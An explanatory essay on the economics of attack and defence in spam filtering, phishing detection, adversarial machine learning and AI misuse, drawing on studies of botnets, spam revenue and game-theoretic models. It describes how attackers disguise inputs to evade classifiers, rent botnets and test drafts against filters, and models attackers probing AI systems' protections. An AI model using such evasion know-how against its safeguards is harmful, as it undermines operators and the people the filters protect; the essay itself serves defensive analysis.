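# Who pays more, attackers or defenders? Measured costs in spam filtering, malware detection, fraud control, content moderation and AI misuse

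## What a cost asymmetry is and how one can be measured

A cost asymmetry is a lasting gap between what a step costs the attacker and what the matching step costs the defender. Defenders run spam filters, malware scanners, payment-fraud checks and content-moderation systems, which sort inputs into what to let through and what to stop. Attackers make money from the bad inputs, and they pay for hijacked computers, fake accounts and labour to get them through. Defenders pay for software and staff, and they also bear the cost of turning away honest customers by mistake. Machine-learning filters have faced such attackers since the late 1990s, and AI developers now run their own filters to keep criminals from misusing their models.

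*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) compared the income of one botnet, a network of hijacked computers that a criminal operator runs remotely, with worldwide spending on spam prevention. The botnet sent about a third of the spam in 2010 and earned its owners about $2.7 million, while spam prevention probably cost more than $1 billion worldwide. On those figures, defenders spent about $370 for every dollar the owners earned.

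However, this division compares one botnet's income of $2.7 million with $1 billion in spending that covers every spam sender in the world. The periods also differ, because the income figure, from the news site Krebs on Security (2012), covers commissions that one spammer and his referrals earned over three years from a single pharmacy programme. Part of the gap remains after a rough correction. If this botnet accounted for only a third of the billion and its owners earned ten times the reported sum, the ratio would still be $333 million to $27 million, or about twelve to one, though it remains unclear what that ratio measures.

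### Four comparisons under one name

Writers use "asymmetry" for at least four comparisons, and the same contest can look lopsided in one and even in another.

**Spending against spending** compares what attackers spend with what defenders spend. The botnet comparison gives only the defenders' spending, because Anderson and colleagues report the criminals' revenue without subtracting their expenses. Revenue puts a rough ceiling on spending, since spammers who stay in business presumably spend less than they take in. If $2.7 million had been the botnet's whole income, its owners would have spent less than that, and the gap in spending would be wider than the gap between the published figures. But the botnet probably had other income, since the same spammer later worked for a rival pharmacy programme.

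The externality ratio, as economists call it, is the harm and expense an activity imposes on others divided by what it earns those who do it. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, put the yearly cost of spam to American firms and consumers at almost $20 billion and the gross revenue of spammers and their merchants at about $200 million, a ratio of roughly 100 to 1. The cost figure covers only the United States while the revenue figure is worldwide, so a ratio for the whole world would be higher.

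Harm has to be defined before anyone can add it up, and Anderson and colleagues split it into three parts. Direct losses, such as stolen money and the hours spent resetting an account, fall on a particular victim. Indirect losses fall on society because the crime exists, as when people avoid online banking or somebody has to clean infected computers. Defence costs cover filters, antivirus software, police work and the important messages that spam filters wrongly discard.

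With that split, they found no single ratio for crime in general. In tax and welfare fraud, defence and enforcement cost much less than the fraudsters steal. In payment-card fraud, defence costs about as much as the losses. For newer crimes such as fake antivirus software, indirect and defence costs came to at least ten times the criminals' earnings. Anderson, Barton and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) and found similar results. The new computer crimes cost a typical citizen tens of cents a year, while defence against the infrastructure behind them and behind payment fraud cost tens of dollars.

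A high externality ratio does not prove that defence is wasteful, because defence keeps some of the harm low. Rao and Reiley say that their $20 billion estimate would be much higher without firms' investment in anti-spam technology.

**One evasion against one renewed detection.** This measure compares the attacker's effort to change an attack so that a detector no longer flags it (evasion) with the defender's effort to detect it again. For example, an attacker alters a phishing page (a fake login page that collects passwords) until it passes, and the defender then has to notice, collect examples and update the detector. Researchers often measure the attacker's effort in queries, the number of times he tests a page against the detector. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) shows how misleading query counts can be. In a 2021 contest, four teams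 disguised ten phishing pages so well that all seven detectors passed them. The winners used 320 queries and the fourth-placed team 9,982, which makes the winners look about thirty times as efficient. But the winners were two specialists who finished on day 42, while the fourth team had automated its attempts and probably put in little human effort. The third-placed entrant, working alone, finished by day 12 with 608 queries. Calendar days are misleading too, because the winners held back on purpose to watch their rivals. Hours of skilled work would be a better measure, but nobody logged them.

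The costs of an attack may fall on the criminal, the operator (the firm that runs the filter), the operator's customers, or bystanders. Criminals do not pay the full price of a botnet, because the owners of the hijacked computers bought the machines. Those owners also pay for the clean-up, which Anderson and colleagues estimate, with high uncertainty, at about $10 billion a year worldwide. The party best placed to act may have little reason to. Internet providers, for example, can contact customers whose computers a botnet has taken over, but much of the harm from those computers falls on strangers who receive their spam. Finnish providers acted on most of the infected machines they detected, while British providers dealt with a small fraction.

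An attacker's gain does not have to equal the defender's loss. Apruzzese and colleagues warn against treating the contest as a zero-sum game, because many firms buy their security from outside suppliers and the money moves between more than two parties.

### How a deployed filter works

The core of a modern filter is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes such as spam and not spam. The operator gathers messages that people have already labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the classifier until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. The classifier then gives each new message a score that roughly measures how suspicious it is. The operator sets a threshold, and the filter acts on any message that scores above it, for example by deleting it or moving it to a junk folder.

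Choosing the threshold is an economic decision. Lowering it stops more spam but produces more false positives, which are legitimate messages wrongly flagged as spam, and raising it does the opposite. No setting eliminates both kinds of error, so two operators with identical classifiers may sensibly choose different thresholds if losing a legitimate message hurts one of them more.

Many operators have people judge the cases whose scores fall in the middle. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a commercial phishing detector that blocks or allows pages automatically when the score is clear and sends uncertain ones to human analysts, whose verdicts become new labelled examples for training. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of pages and passed 9,174 to the analysts. Classifiers need retraining because their accuracy decays as their inputs change. Attackers cause only part of this decay,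 which is called drift. The researchers went through about 4,600 of the uncertain pages to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the classifier. The rest looked unlike anything in the training data for other reasons, such as a company's new logo. In that sample, about 98% of the reviewers' work therefore came from something other than attempts to fool the classifier, and the operator would have had to pay for it even if no attacker had tried to evade detection.

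Large operators put several filters in a row. Facebook's anti-spam system, which the same study describes, checks whether a script is performing an action, whether the account behind it is genuine, whether the account behaves like a normal user's, and only then whether the content itself breaks a rule. An attacker has to pass every layer and, if he fails, usually cannot tell which one caught him. A mildly suspicious result at one layer may only tighten the limits at another. All of this increases the number of attempts he has to make, so query counts from a contest against a single detector are probably too low for a layered system.

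### Fixed and marginal costs

A fixed cost is what someone must spend once, whatever the volume. A marginal cost is the cost of one more unit, such as a message, a fake account or a reviewed payment.

A spammer's fixed costs are building or renting the botnet and writing the software. Sending one more message costs almost nothing. Evading detection also has a fixed cost, which can be larger than the cost of disguising each attack. In an exchange quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that computing a disguise for one malicious file is the cheap part. The expense lies in engineering a tool that produces many different attacks with no common feature that a defender could use to recognise them all.

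The defender's fixed costs include developing the filter, gathering the first labelled examples and retraining, which recurs but hardly depends on how many messages arrive. The marginal cost varies widely from message to message. Scoring one more message takes a little computing time, but sending it to an analyst takes minutes of paid work, and a false positive may drive away a customer. An attacker who can write messages that the filter can't classify confidently therefore costs the defender more than one who sends ten times as many obvious ones.

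### When an attack pays

An attack is profitable when *p* × *v* > *c*, where *p* is the success rate, *v* is the profit per success and *c* is the cost per attempt. A filter that blocks a share *b* of attempts changes the condition to (1 − *b*) × *p* × *v* > *c*, because the attacker still pays for blocked attempts.

A hypothetical seller of fake watches pays $100 to send a million messages. One in 100,000 recipients buys, and he makes $50 on each sale.

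| Per million messages sent | Arrive | Sales | Income | Sending cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000,000 | 10 | $500 | $100 | +$400 |
| Filter blocks 90% | 100,000 | 1 | $50 | $100 | −$50 |
| Filter blocks 90%, cheaper sending | 100,000 | 1 | $50 | $20 | +$30 |

Without the filter, the sender can spend up to $500 per million messages before he loses money. Blocking 90% of the messages lowers that limit to $50. His present costs are above $50, so he should stop, but a rival who can send a million messages for $20 should continue.

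Suppose the rival also has a fixed cost of $3,000 for mailing software. Without the filter, he earns $480 per million messages and recovers that cost after 6.25 million. With the filter, he earns $30 per million and has to send 100 million. A filter that reduces an attacker's income without pushing him below break-even can therefore give him a reason to send far more messages, all of which the operator has to process.

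The same arithmetic applies to evasion. Suppose the rival can pay $500 for a rewording that gets half of his messages past the filter. He then makes five sales per million messages instead of one, an extra $200, so the rewording pays for itself after 2.5 million messages. Whether he can send that many depends on how soon the operator retrains the filter. Halving the time to retrain may hurt him more than a small gain in accuracy would. Unlike formal game models, this example holds the defender's behaviour fixed.

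### Where the numbers come from

Evidence on cost asymmetries comes from several sources. Economists build models. Computer scientists have infiltrated criminal operations, and others have recorded black-market prices or observed what happened after a takedown or new rule affected attackers. Operators publish some of their records, and banks and trade bodies publish losses. Contest organisers let teams attack a detector under known rules, and companies report the attacks they see in the field.

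Loss and volume figures need particular care. A 2007 estimate that phishing could earn criminals $320 million a year came from multiplying the number of victims by a survey's average loss of $572. Anderson and colleagues call that average "extremely suspect" because a few huge reported losses tend to inflate the average in small surveys. Dutch police took down a botnet that was said to contain 30 million machines, but the evidence pointed to about 3 million. Anderson and colleagues list their own estimates in a table without adding them up, because a total would obscure the good figures by mixing them with rough ones.

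Some recent work does not use cost totals. *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* (Schneier, 2025) describes a framework by Jason Healey and Tarang Jain that follows trends in reports that security companies and the FBI already publish. Healey and Jain found improvement in several areas, including software vulnerabilities, but none yet in the consequences of attacks. Such trends can show which side is gaining an advantage, but not what either side's next move would cost.

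Totals, even accurate ones, do not measure a cost asymmetry either. For example, a German call centre that helped people clean infected computers notified 315,518 people in its first year and cost about €2 million, or a little over €6 each. But fewer than 1% of them needed help by telephone, and a call lasted about 15 minutes, so each additional person notified took less than ten seconds of staff phone time on average. Most of the €6 went on setting up and running the centre. Anderson and colleagues therefore expected that reaching everyone with an infected machine, about four times as many people, would cost well under €10 million.

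The $370 spent per dollar earned is an average of the same kind. If the botnet had sent twice as much spam of a sort the filters already caught, worldwide spending on spam prevention would hardly have changed. If it had found a way past every filter, spending might have jumped without any increase in the botnet's volume. If its owners had shut it down, the filters would have stayed in place against other spammers.

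## What economic models of attack and defence predict

Unlike totals and averages, economic models can show how attackers and defenders would respond to a price change, provided the models' assumptions hold. The models in this section assign each side its own costs and rewards and use them to predict each side's choices. Most extend the break-even rule for a single attacker by letting the defender choose as well, and several imply that a defender can be right to leave a known weakness unfixed.

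### The price of a disguise

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between the filter's operator and the spammer. The operator bears a cost for each feature of a message the filter checks, such as a word or the sender's address, and for each real message it blocks or spam message it lets through. The spammer bears a cost for each feature changed and gains when the message gets through.

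Their filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each feature separately and blocks a message when the total exceeds a threshold. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the total down to the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message scores 6 points above the threshold and that a thousand delivered copies bring in $0.50. Misspelling the product's name takes off 4 points and costs $0.20 in lost sales, because some readers no longer recognise it. Adding a paragraph from a news story takes off 3 points and costs $0.10 in extra sending. Leaving out the price takes off 5 points and costs $0.40. The cheapest disguise that works is the misspelling plus the news story, which costs $0.30 and leaves the spammer $0.20. If the operator retrains the filter and the same message now scores 9 points above the threshold, the cheapest disguise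 costs $0.60, which is more than the message brings in, so the spammer is better off not disguising it.

So the operator only needs a filter that costs more to fool than a delivered message earns. Dalvi and colleagues also computed the operator's best reply to a spammer who disguises messages optimally, and in their experiments the resulting filter did much better than a standard one. But they assumed that the spammer knows every weight in the filter and that each side knows the other's costs. They also concentrated on a single move by each side, because a full equilibrium, in which neither side could gain by changing its strategy alone, is generally too hard to compute.

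*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. The attacker starts from the message he would ideally send, and each unit of change to each feature has a set cost. He can submit test messages to see whether they pass, and he looks for the lowest-cost message that does. Lowd and Meek found efficient ways to do this against linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as naive Bayes does, and tried them on real spam-filtering data. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li) later generalised these results well beyond linear classifiers.

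On this account, secrecy adds a fixed cost for the attacker, who has to probe the filter but can then reuse what he learns on every message until the operator retrains it. That cost is harder to estimate. The theory measures it in queries, but the number of queries proved a poor guide to human effort in the phishing contest that Apruzzese and colleagues described. The theory also assumes that the attacker gets a clear answer to each query, which layered systems rarely give.

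### Attacks that work but don't pay

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley try to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year, even though most have weak security. They argue that an attacker who works in bulk usually cannot tell in advance which targets are weak. He has to pay to attack all of them, so the attack must be profitable on average.

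Their example is a bank customer whose password is her dog's name. Suppose finding out a dog's name costs $1 of somebody's time, one customer in a thousand uses it as a password, and a broken account yields $500. Attacking a million customers would open 1,000 accounts and bring in $500,000, but it would cost $1 million. Nobody attacks, so the thousand careless customers are safe because an attacker would also have to spend money on the other 999,000.

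This argument covers only bulk attacks. An attacker who could pick out the thousand in advance would spend $1,000 to earn $500,000, so cheaper ways to sort targets can make an unprofitable attack profitable. A single rich or famous target may also be worth the cost.

### When a hardened classifier is worth having

Machine-learning researchers have spent much of their effort on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer alters training inputs in the same way and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. This makes the classifier harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary inputs. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) presents a game-theoretic model of when that trade-off is worthwhile.

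The attacker in this model has initial costs, which include studying the target, collecting data, buying hardware and training a copy of the classifier to practise on. She also pays a running cost for each input she alters, and receives a reward for each success and sometimes a penalty for each failure. She controls at most a fixed share of the inputs. The defender has initial costs (data, training, staff) and a running cost per input, and gains or loses according to how many inputs the classifier labels correctly. Both sides choose at the same time.

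Attacking pays when the success rate is higher than

(running cost + penalty) ÷ (reward + penalty).

If a successful attack earns $1, each attempt costs one cent and failure carries no penalty, attacking is profitable when more than 1% of attempts succeed. If each failure also costs the attacker $1, for instance because she loses an account, more than 50.5% of attempts must succeed. Samsinger and colleagues think that penalties are negligible in practice and that rewards are far larger than running costs, so a rational attacker would attack as much as she can.

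The attacker's initial costs do not appear in the condition because the model makes her pay them even if she never attacks. This assumption simplifies the mathematics but is economically doubtful, because someone deciding whether to build an evasion tool can still avoid the cost of building it. Berlin, the head of AI at Sophos, said that engineering the tool is the main expense of evasion.

For the defender, running costs hardly matter, since a hardened classifier usually has the same architecture as an ordinary one and takes as long to run. If both kinds of error are equally costly, he should leave the classifier unhardened when the share of adversarial inputs is at or below

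accuracy lost on clean inputs ÷ (accuracy lost on clean inputs + accuracy gained on adversarial inputs).

In the main example used by Samsinger and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images (a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories) from 95.2% to 87.3%. They calculated from published accuracy figures that the hardened model gives more correct answers overall than the original only when at least about 17% of inputs are adversarial. For example, a loss of 8 points on clean inputs and a gain of 39 on adversarial ones gives 8 ÷ (8 + 39), or 17%.

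They expect the real share of adversarial inputs to be much lower, perhaps 1%, or 100 out of every 10,000. The ordinary model gets about 475 of the 9,900 clean inputs wrong, so if it also fails on every adversarial one, it makes about 575 errors. The hardened model gets about 1,257 clean inputs wrong, so it would make more than twice as many errors even if it stopped all 100 attacks. The defender should therefore use the ordinary model, even though he knows that the attacker will attack at every opportunity.

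The threshold varies with the defence. Samsinger and colleagues put it at about 10% for another version of adversarial training. Goodfellow (2018) had made a similar calculation for ImageNet, a much larger image collection, in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. He found that one hardened model was preferable when the share of attacks exceeded about 7.1%, and that a rival defence was not the best choice at any share. He also noted that researchers measure a hardened model's accuracy against particular attacks, and a stronger attack may lower it. The true thresholds are therefore probably higher than the published ones.

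The most important assumption is that all errors cost the same. In the 1% example, hardening adds about 782 errors on clean inputs and, with a gain of 39 points, prevents about 39 on adversarial ones. Hardening would be worthwhile only if a successful attack cost the defender more than 20 times as much as an ordinary mistake. That is unlikely for a photo-sorting service but may well be true for a bank. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), give the example of a loan that a classifier wrongly approves. An ordinary borrower may repay the money, or a court may make him, but a criminal has already moved it abroad.

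Raff and colleagues reach much the same rule with a shorter argument. They assume that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds and that a hardened model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a hardened model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, so it can lose less than one percentage point. By the same rule, the CIFAR-10 model, which lost 7.9 points, would be worth using only if attacks made up more than 8% of its inputs. These figures leave out the cost of training, which Raff and colleagues say can be 100 to more than 1,000 times as high for a hardened model.

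Raff and colleagues advise most companies to make attacks harder by changing the system around the classifier. An operator can require a credit card or a registered key before accepting inputs, which raises the attacker's cost per attempt. Retraining every quarter makes earlier attacks less effective, and labelling a random sample of inputs by hand gives the operator an upper estimate of how many are attacks. In one case they discuss, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues would have required people to register in person and receive a cryptographic key, which makes the quality of the face recognition much less important. They still recommend hardened models for governments, banks and companies whose models go into other firms' products. However, their case for doing without hardening elsewhere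 depends heavily on how often attacks happen in each setting, which is their own judgement.

A more basic objection to that judgement is that the share of attacks may depend on the defence. Goodfellow notes that weaker models may attract more attacks, and that an attacker who has found one mistake can send the same input repeatedly. An operator who measures a 1% share today and leaves the classifier unchanged may see 20% one month after somebody finds a reliable trick. The calculation is safer where the operator can retrain quickly or limit how many inputs one person submits.

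### When both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens if attackers and defenders both increase their spending. In one of their models, an attacker and a defender independently search the same program for flaws. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws it finds and the defender misses. If a program has 10 flaws and both sides search equally hard, the expected results are as follows.

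| Flaws each side finds | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws only the attacker knows | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

When both sides search little for flaws, they seldom find the same ones, and more searching by both helps the attacker. Once the defender has found about half the flaws, more searching by both leaves the attacker with fewer that the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling and find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a small defending army leaves gaps in its line that a larger one would fill.

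The result assumes that the number of flaws is finite and that no new ones appear during the search. If the two sides tend to find the same flaws, perhaps because they use similar tools, the defender does better than in the table. The result also requires the defender to search for flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that the later, defensive phase arrives only if companies invest in defence, and many might not.

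*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) reaches a conclusion less favourable to defenders. It examines the ratio of how much one more unit of attacking AI raises insecurity to how much one more unit of defensive AI lowers it. In its model, attackers' AI also makes existing defences less effective, and this effect grows with the amount of defence. For a given amount of attack spending, the ratio therefore moves in the attacker's favour as defences accumulate. Which model fits better probably depends on whether the defender is fixing flaws permanently, as when repairing a program, or maintaining a detector that attackers can wear down.

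### Paying enough to deter

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other sees the commitment before responding. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) applies this to the operator of an AI system and an attacker looking for a way past its protections. The operator first buys testing, which finds weaknesses before the attacker does, and incident response, which shortens the time a successful attacker can stay. The attacker then decides how much effort to put into searching. He pays for that effort in advance and earns money for as long as his method works.

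He gives up when

discovery rate × repair rate ≥ (his gain per unit of time × his search speed) ÷ his cost of effort.

Because the two rates multiply, an operator who repairs twice as fast can deter the same attacker with half the discovery rate. In the numerical examples, the attacker is deterred when the product of the two rates reaches 4. Below that level, the attacker's effort can rise as the operator's discovery rate rises. If the repair rate stays at 1 and the discovery rate goes from 0.25 to 1, the attacker's effort rises from 0.75 to 1, because he has to search faster to make the discovery before the operator does. His chance of success still falls, from 75% to 50%. Beyond that point his effort declines, and at a discovery rate of 4 he stops. Ebel and Mitra had already found a similar rise and fall in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*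 (2022), and they call the investment at which the attacker quits the "price of deterrence".

Paying that price does not always make sense. When discovery is expensive, the operator should buy some protection, or none beyond what is already in place, and accept the remaining attacks. Cheaper attacks make deterrence harder to justify and shift the best spending towards repair. In one example, Majumdar and Chavan cut the attacker's cost to an eighth. An operator who could buy only discovery would then have a total cost, including both spending and losses, of 6.57. An operator who could also buy faster repair would spend all the extra money on that, for a total of 4.10. These numbers are illustrative, and Majumdar and Chavan did not fit them to data on real attacks.

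They also prove that continued testing eventually blocks every attack if the number of possible attacks is finite, each has some minimum chance of discovery in every round, and repairs last. How long this takes depends mainly on how much each repair covers. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks and testers find one at random each round. Blocking them one at a time takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into 10 equal families and each repair blocks a whole family, it takes about 29 rounds. If the set of attacks keeps growing, as it does when a chatbot accepts longer conversations, testers can eventually block any particular attack while others always remain open.

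### Predictions to check, and assumptions that may fail

Several of these predictions can be tested by measurement. Attackers should use the cheapest disguise that works and abandon a line of business when even that disguise costs more than the business earns. Operators who see few attacks, or lose little from each, should knowingly leave weaknesses in place. The number of attacks should be a poor measure of a defence, since a moderate improvement can increase attackers' effort while reducing the harm they do.

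The models predict different responses to a modest rise in attackers' costs. In Samsinger and colleagues' model, the attacker carries on unchanged until costs pass the break-even point, then stops entirely. In Majumdar and Chavan's, the attacker cuts back gradually. Real attackers have different costs, so even if each behaves as Samsinger and colleagues suppose, total attacks should fall gradually as the least efficient attackers drop out. A sudden collapse would suggest that most attackers depended on the same supplier or had nearly the same costs.

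These models assume that players know each other's costs, which is false, though a rough guess may be enough for some of the results. They also assume that attackers seek profit, which is not true of governments or of people who attack out of malice. The models count only the defender's own losses, although much of the harm falls on other people, and this is probably their most important weakness for spam and fraud.

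Majumdar and Chavan's formulas show how much it can matter who bears the loss. This example uses their illustrative values, holds the repair rate at 1, and assumes that each extra unit of discovery costs 0.9. An operator who bears the whole loss should raise his discovery rate from 1 to 4, at which point the attacker gives up. If half of the loss falls on his customers or on strangers, his best choice is to raise it only to about 1.2, and the attacker succeeds about 44% of the time.

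## What spam earned and what it cost everyone else

The models predict whether an attack pays from its success rate, the profit from each success and the cost of each attempt. Outsiders seldom know any of these for a criminal business. Spam is an exception because computer scientists found several ways to get inside the trade and measure it between 2008 and 2011. Their figures make it possible to check the break-even rule against a real campaign. They also supply the $200 million a year that spam earned in Rao and Reiley's ratio. The evidence for the ratio's other figure, $20 billion of harm, is weaker.

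### Inside the Storm botnet

The Storm botnet had three levels. A few master servers, probably under the owners' direct control, assigned the work. Hijacked computers called workers requested jobs, received a message template and a list of addresses, sent the mail and reported which deliveries had succeeded. Other hijacked computers, called proxies, relayed messages between the workers and the master servers. Storm turned any infected machine that could accept connections from the internet into a proxy, so researchers could run one by deliberately infecting their own computer.

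For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues ran eight of these proxies. They passed on the master servers' orders but swapped the web addresses in the messages, so that anyone who clicked arrived at the researchers' near-exact replica of the advertised pharmacy, which had a working shopping cart. Visitors who tried to check out got an error and were never asked for a name or card number. The researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale. They defended the experiment because the same workers would otherwise have sent the same messages through another proxy, and some recipients now landed on a harmless site.

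The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in March and April 2008.

| Stage | Number | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that workers tried to send | 347,590,389 | |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | about 1 in 4 |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 1 in 12.4 million |

Security companies use programs to inspect the links in spam, and these can look like customers. Kanich and colleagues excluded them based on behaviour, such as one machine following links from several messages. Mistakes here could distort the number of visits but not sales, because no such program ever completed a purchase.

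Two other campaigns spread Storm itself. Their messages promised an electronic postcard and told recipients to install a program to see it. The researchers substituted a harmless program that reported back when somebody ran it. About 124 million messages produced 541 reports, or one for every 229,000 messages. Recipients were therefore about 54 times as likely to run a free program as to buy pills.

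The 28 orders came to $2,731.88, and all but one were for male-enhancement products. The team's proxies handled only about 1.5% of Storm's workers, which suggests revenue of about $7,000 a day for the whole botnet, or $9,500 on days when the campaign was active. Kanich and colleagues extrapolated this to about $3.5 million a year but warned that doing so from such a small sample was risky. A true sales rate a third lower or almost 50% higher could easily have produced 28 orders by chance.

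### What the merchants took

Spammers who advertised pills usually worked on commission. A pharmacy programme supplied the shop, the drugs and the card processing, and paid spammers a share of each sale they brought in. So the programmes' income was larger than the spammers', and researchers had to measure it separately.

A 2011 study that Anderson and colleagues describe used order numbers to estimate the sales of seven pharmacy programmes. The researchers placed a series of orders with each programme and found that it numbered its orders in sequence, whichever advertiser had sent the customer. In an invented example, if an order placed on the first of the month is number 50,000 and one placed on the thirtieth is number 62,000, the programme took about 12,000 orders in between. The seven programmes together took more than 82,000 orders a month, which the researchers valued at about $6 million.

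This method counts some orders that never produced money, because the customer gave up just before entering a card number or the bank declined the card. It can also undervalue orders at shops that sell restricted drugs such as opiates, which can double a programme's revenue. Records leaked during a feud between programmes later showed average revenue of $125 per order, so Anderson and colleagues raised the monthly figure to $8 million. They believed that the seven programmes made up at least a third of the organised trade, so they put the whole market at no more than $24 million a month, or $288 million for 2010.

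Spam brought in only part of this money, because the programmes also paid people who manipulated search results. Out of every $100 that customers paid, advertisers received $35 to $40, suppliers and shippers about $20, and banks and payment agents $10 to $15. The programmes' operators kept $10 to $20 after their remaining expenses.

### The price of a botnet

Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues studied the spam business from the botnet operators' side in *The Underground Economy of Spam*. In August 2010 they identified 30 servers that controlled the Cutwail botnet and asked the companies hosting them to shut them down. More than 20 went offline, and some of the hosting companies gave the researchers access to a total of 16 servers. The servers' databases recorded 1.7 trillion attempts to send a message since June 2009, of which mail servers accepted about 517 billion, or 30%. The researchers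 also obtained a copy of Spamdot.biz, a private forum where spammers advertised to each other.

| What spammers bought on the forum | Advertised price |
|---|---|
| Sending, in small lots | $100 to $500 per million messages |
| Rent of a botnet able to send 100 million messages a day | $10,000 a month |
| Email addresses | $25 to $50 per million |
| 1,000 infected computers in Asia | about $13 |
| 1,000 infected computers in Europe | about $35 |
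| 1,000 infected computers in the United States | about $125 |

Renters got a web page for designing their campaigns, a manual and customer support. The software also tested each draft against a private copy of SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, so that the renter could revise the draft until it passed. Lowd and Meek had measured the attacker's effort in queries to the filter, and here the queries cost nothing and the defender never saw them. Gmail could still block a draft that passed SpamAssassin.

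Botnets lost usable machines quickly. Blacklists, which are shared lists of machines known to send spam, included 13% of Cutwail's computers within an hour of their coming online, 46% within three hours and 90% within about 18. Forum members reported that a botnet could lose half its machines in a day. Stone-Gross and colleagues estimated that the operators repeatedly paid between $1,500 and $15,000 for replacements. That range is what 121,000 infected computers, the average number online in a day, would cost at the Asian and American prices.

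"The Underground Economy of Spam" estimates that the operators of the Cutwail botnet had made a profit of $1.7 million to $4.2 million since June 2009. The lower figure is almost exactly what they would have earned by charging the bulk rate of $3.33 per million for the 517 billion messages that mail servers accepted. It therefore looks like an estimate of revenue, from which the operators still had to pay for replacement machines, servers and staff.

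### Who could afford to send spam

Kanich and colleagues assumed that the spammer received half of each sale, which comes to about $1,366 for the Storm campaign. To break even, he could spend no more than $3.93 per million messages.

| How the spammer sends 347.6 million messages | Price per million | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small lots, 2010, dearest | $500 | $173,800 | −$172,400 |
| Small lots, 2010, cheapest | $100 | $34,800 | −$33,400 |
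| Small lots, 2008 | $80 | $27,800 | −$26,400 |
| Botnet rented by the month, 2010 | $3.33 | $1,160 | +$210 |

Anyone who paid to send spam in small lots would have lost almost everything he spent. Renting a whole botnet roughly broke even, but a 40% commission, the rate the large programme SpamIt paid, would have brought in $1,093 and turned the small gain into a loss of about $65. Repeat customers would have helped, since they accounted for as much as a third of revenue in large programmes. The renter also needed addresses. The campaign's 214 million different addresses would have cost between $1,300 and $2,700 at the bulk value that Stone-Gross and colleagues gave one very large list, so he had to use the same list for several campaigns.

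A rented botnet's 100 million messages a day may mean messages that mail servers accepted, as the researchers' estimate of Cutwail's profit suggests. In that case, the Storm campaign would have cost a renter only about $280, and the renter would have made a good profit. Someone buying in small lots would still have lost money, because 82.7 million accepted messages at $80 per million cost about $6,600.

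Storm kept sending pharmacy spam that would have lost a paying customer a great deal of money, so Kanich and colleagues concluded that its owners were probably selling the pills themselves, or at least collecting the commission. The pharmacy campaign also used address lists with virtually the same mixture of email providers as the campaign that spread Storm, which only the owners had a reason to run. An owner's costs were mostly wages, which the researchers guessed to be those of two or three good programmers.

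Cutwail's rentals fit this account. Sixteen of the rented instances (copies of the control software, each with its own campaigns) sent phishing messages and six sent malware, while very few advertised drugs. A stolen bank login or an infected office computer can be worth far more than a commission on pills, so phishers could afford the rent more easily than pill sellers.

Later figures suggest that margins became even thinner. Grum, a botnet that sent 18 billion messages a day before police shut it down in 2012, earned its operators nearly $3 million a year from drug advertising, according to MIT Technology Review (2016). If Grum kept up that volume all year, it earned about $0.46 per million messages. That is a seventh of what Cutwail charged its best customers, so spamming at that rate could be profitable only for someone who already owned the machines.

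A filter therefore did not need to stop all spam to drive out most potential spammers. Kanich and colleagues made the same point when they called such spammers "economically susceptible to new defenses". But the spammers who remained had the lowest marginal costs, and a further small improvement in filtering would have given them a reason to send more, as with the watch seller.

### Adding up the harm

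Rao and Reiley count three main costs of spam: users' lost time, the servers that handle the extra traffic, and the software and services that filter spam. They estimate the total cost at 56 to 187 times spammers' revenue.

In an earlier summary, Rao and Reiley compared this ratio with those of other activities that burden strangers. They calculated that spam's ratio was at least 100 times that of pollution from driving and about three times that of car theft. Most of the benefit of a car journey goes to the person who pays for the petrol, whereas a car thief sells a car for much less than it was worth to its owner. A spammer earns a few dollars for every million people he bothers, which makes spam's ratio higher still.

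User time is the easiest part of the $20 billion total to check. It is the number of spam messages that get past filters, multiplied by the value of the roughly five seconds a person spends on each, which is about 3.5 cents at an illustrative wage of $25 an hour. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), by an economist who had discussed the paper at a conference, puts the number of messages at 900,000 a day. That would make the cost of user time $11 million a year, less than 0.1% of the total. The number must be a slip for 900 million, which gives $11.4 billion, more than half the total.

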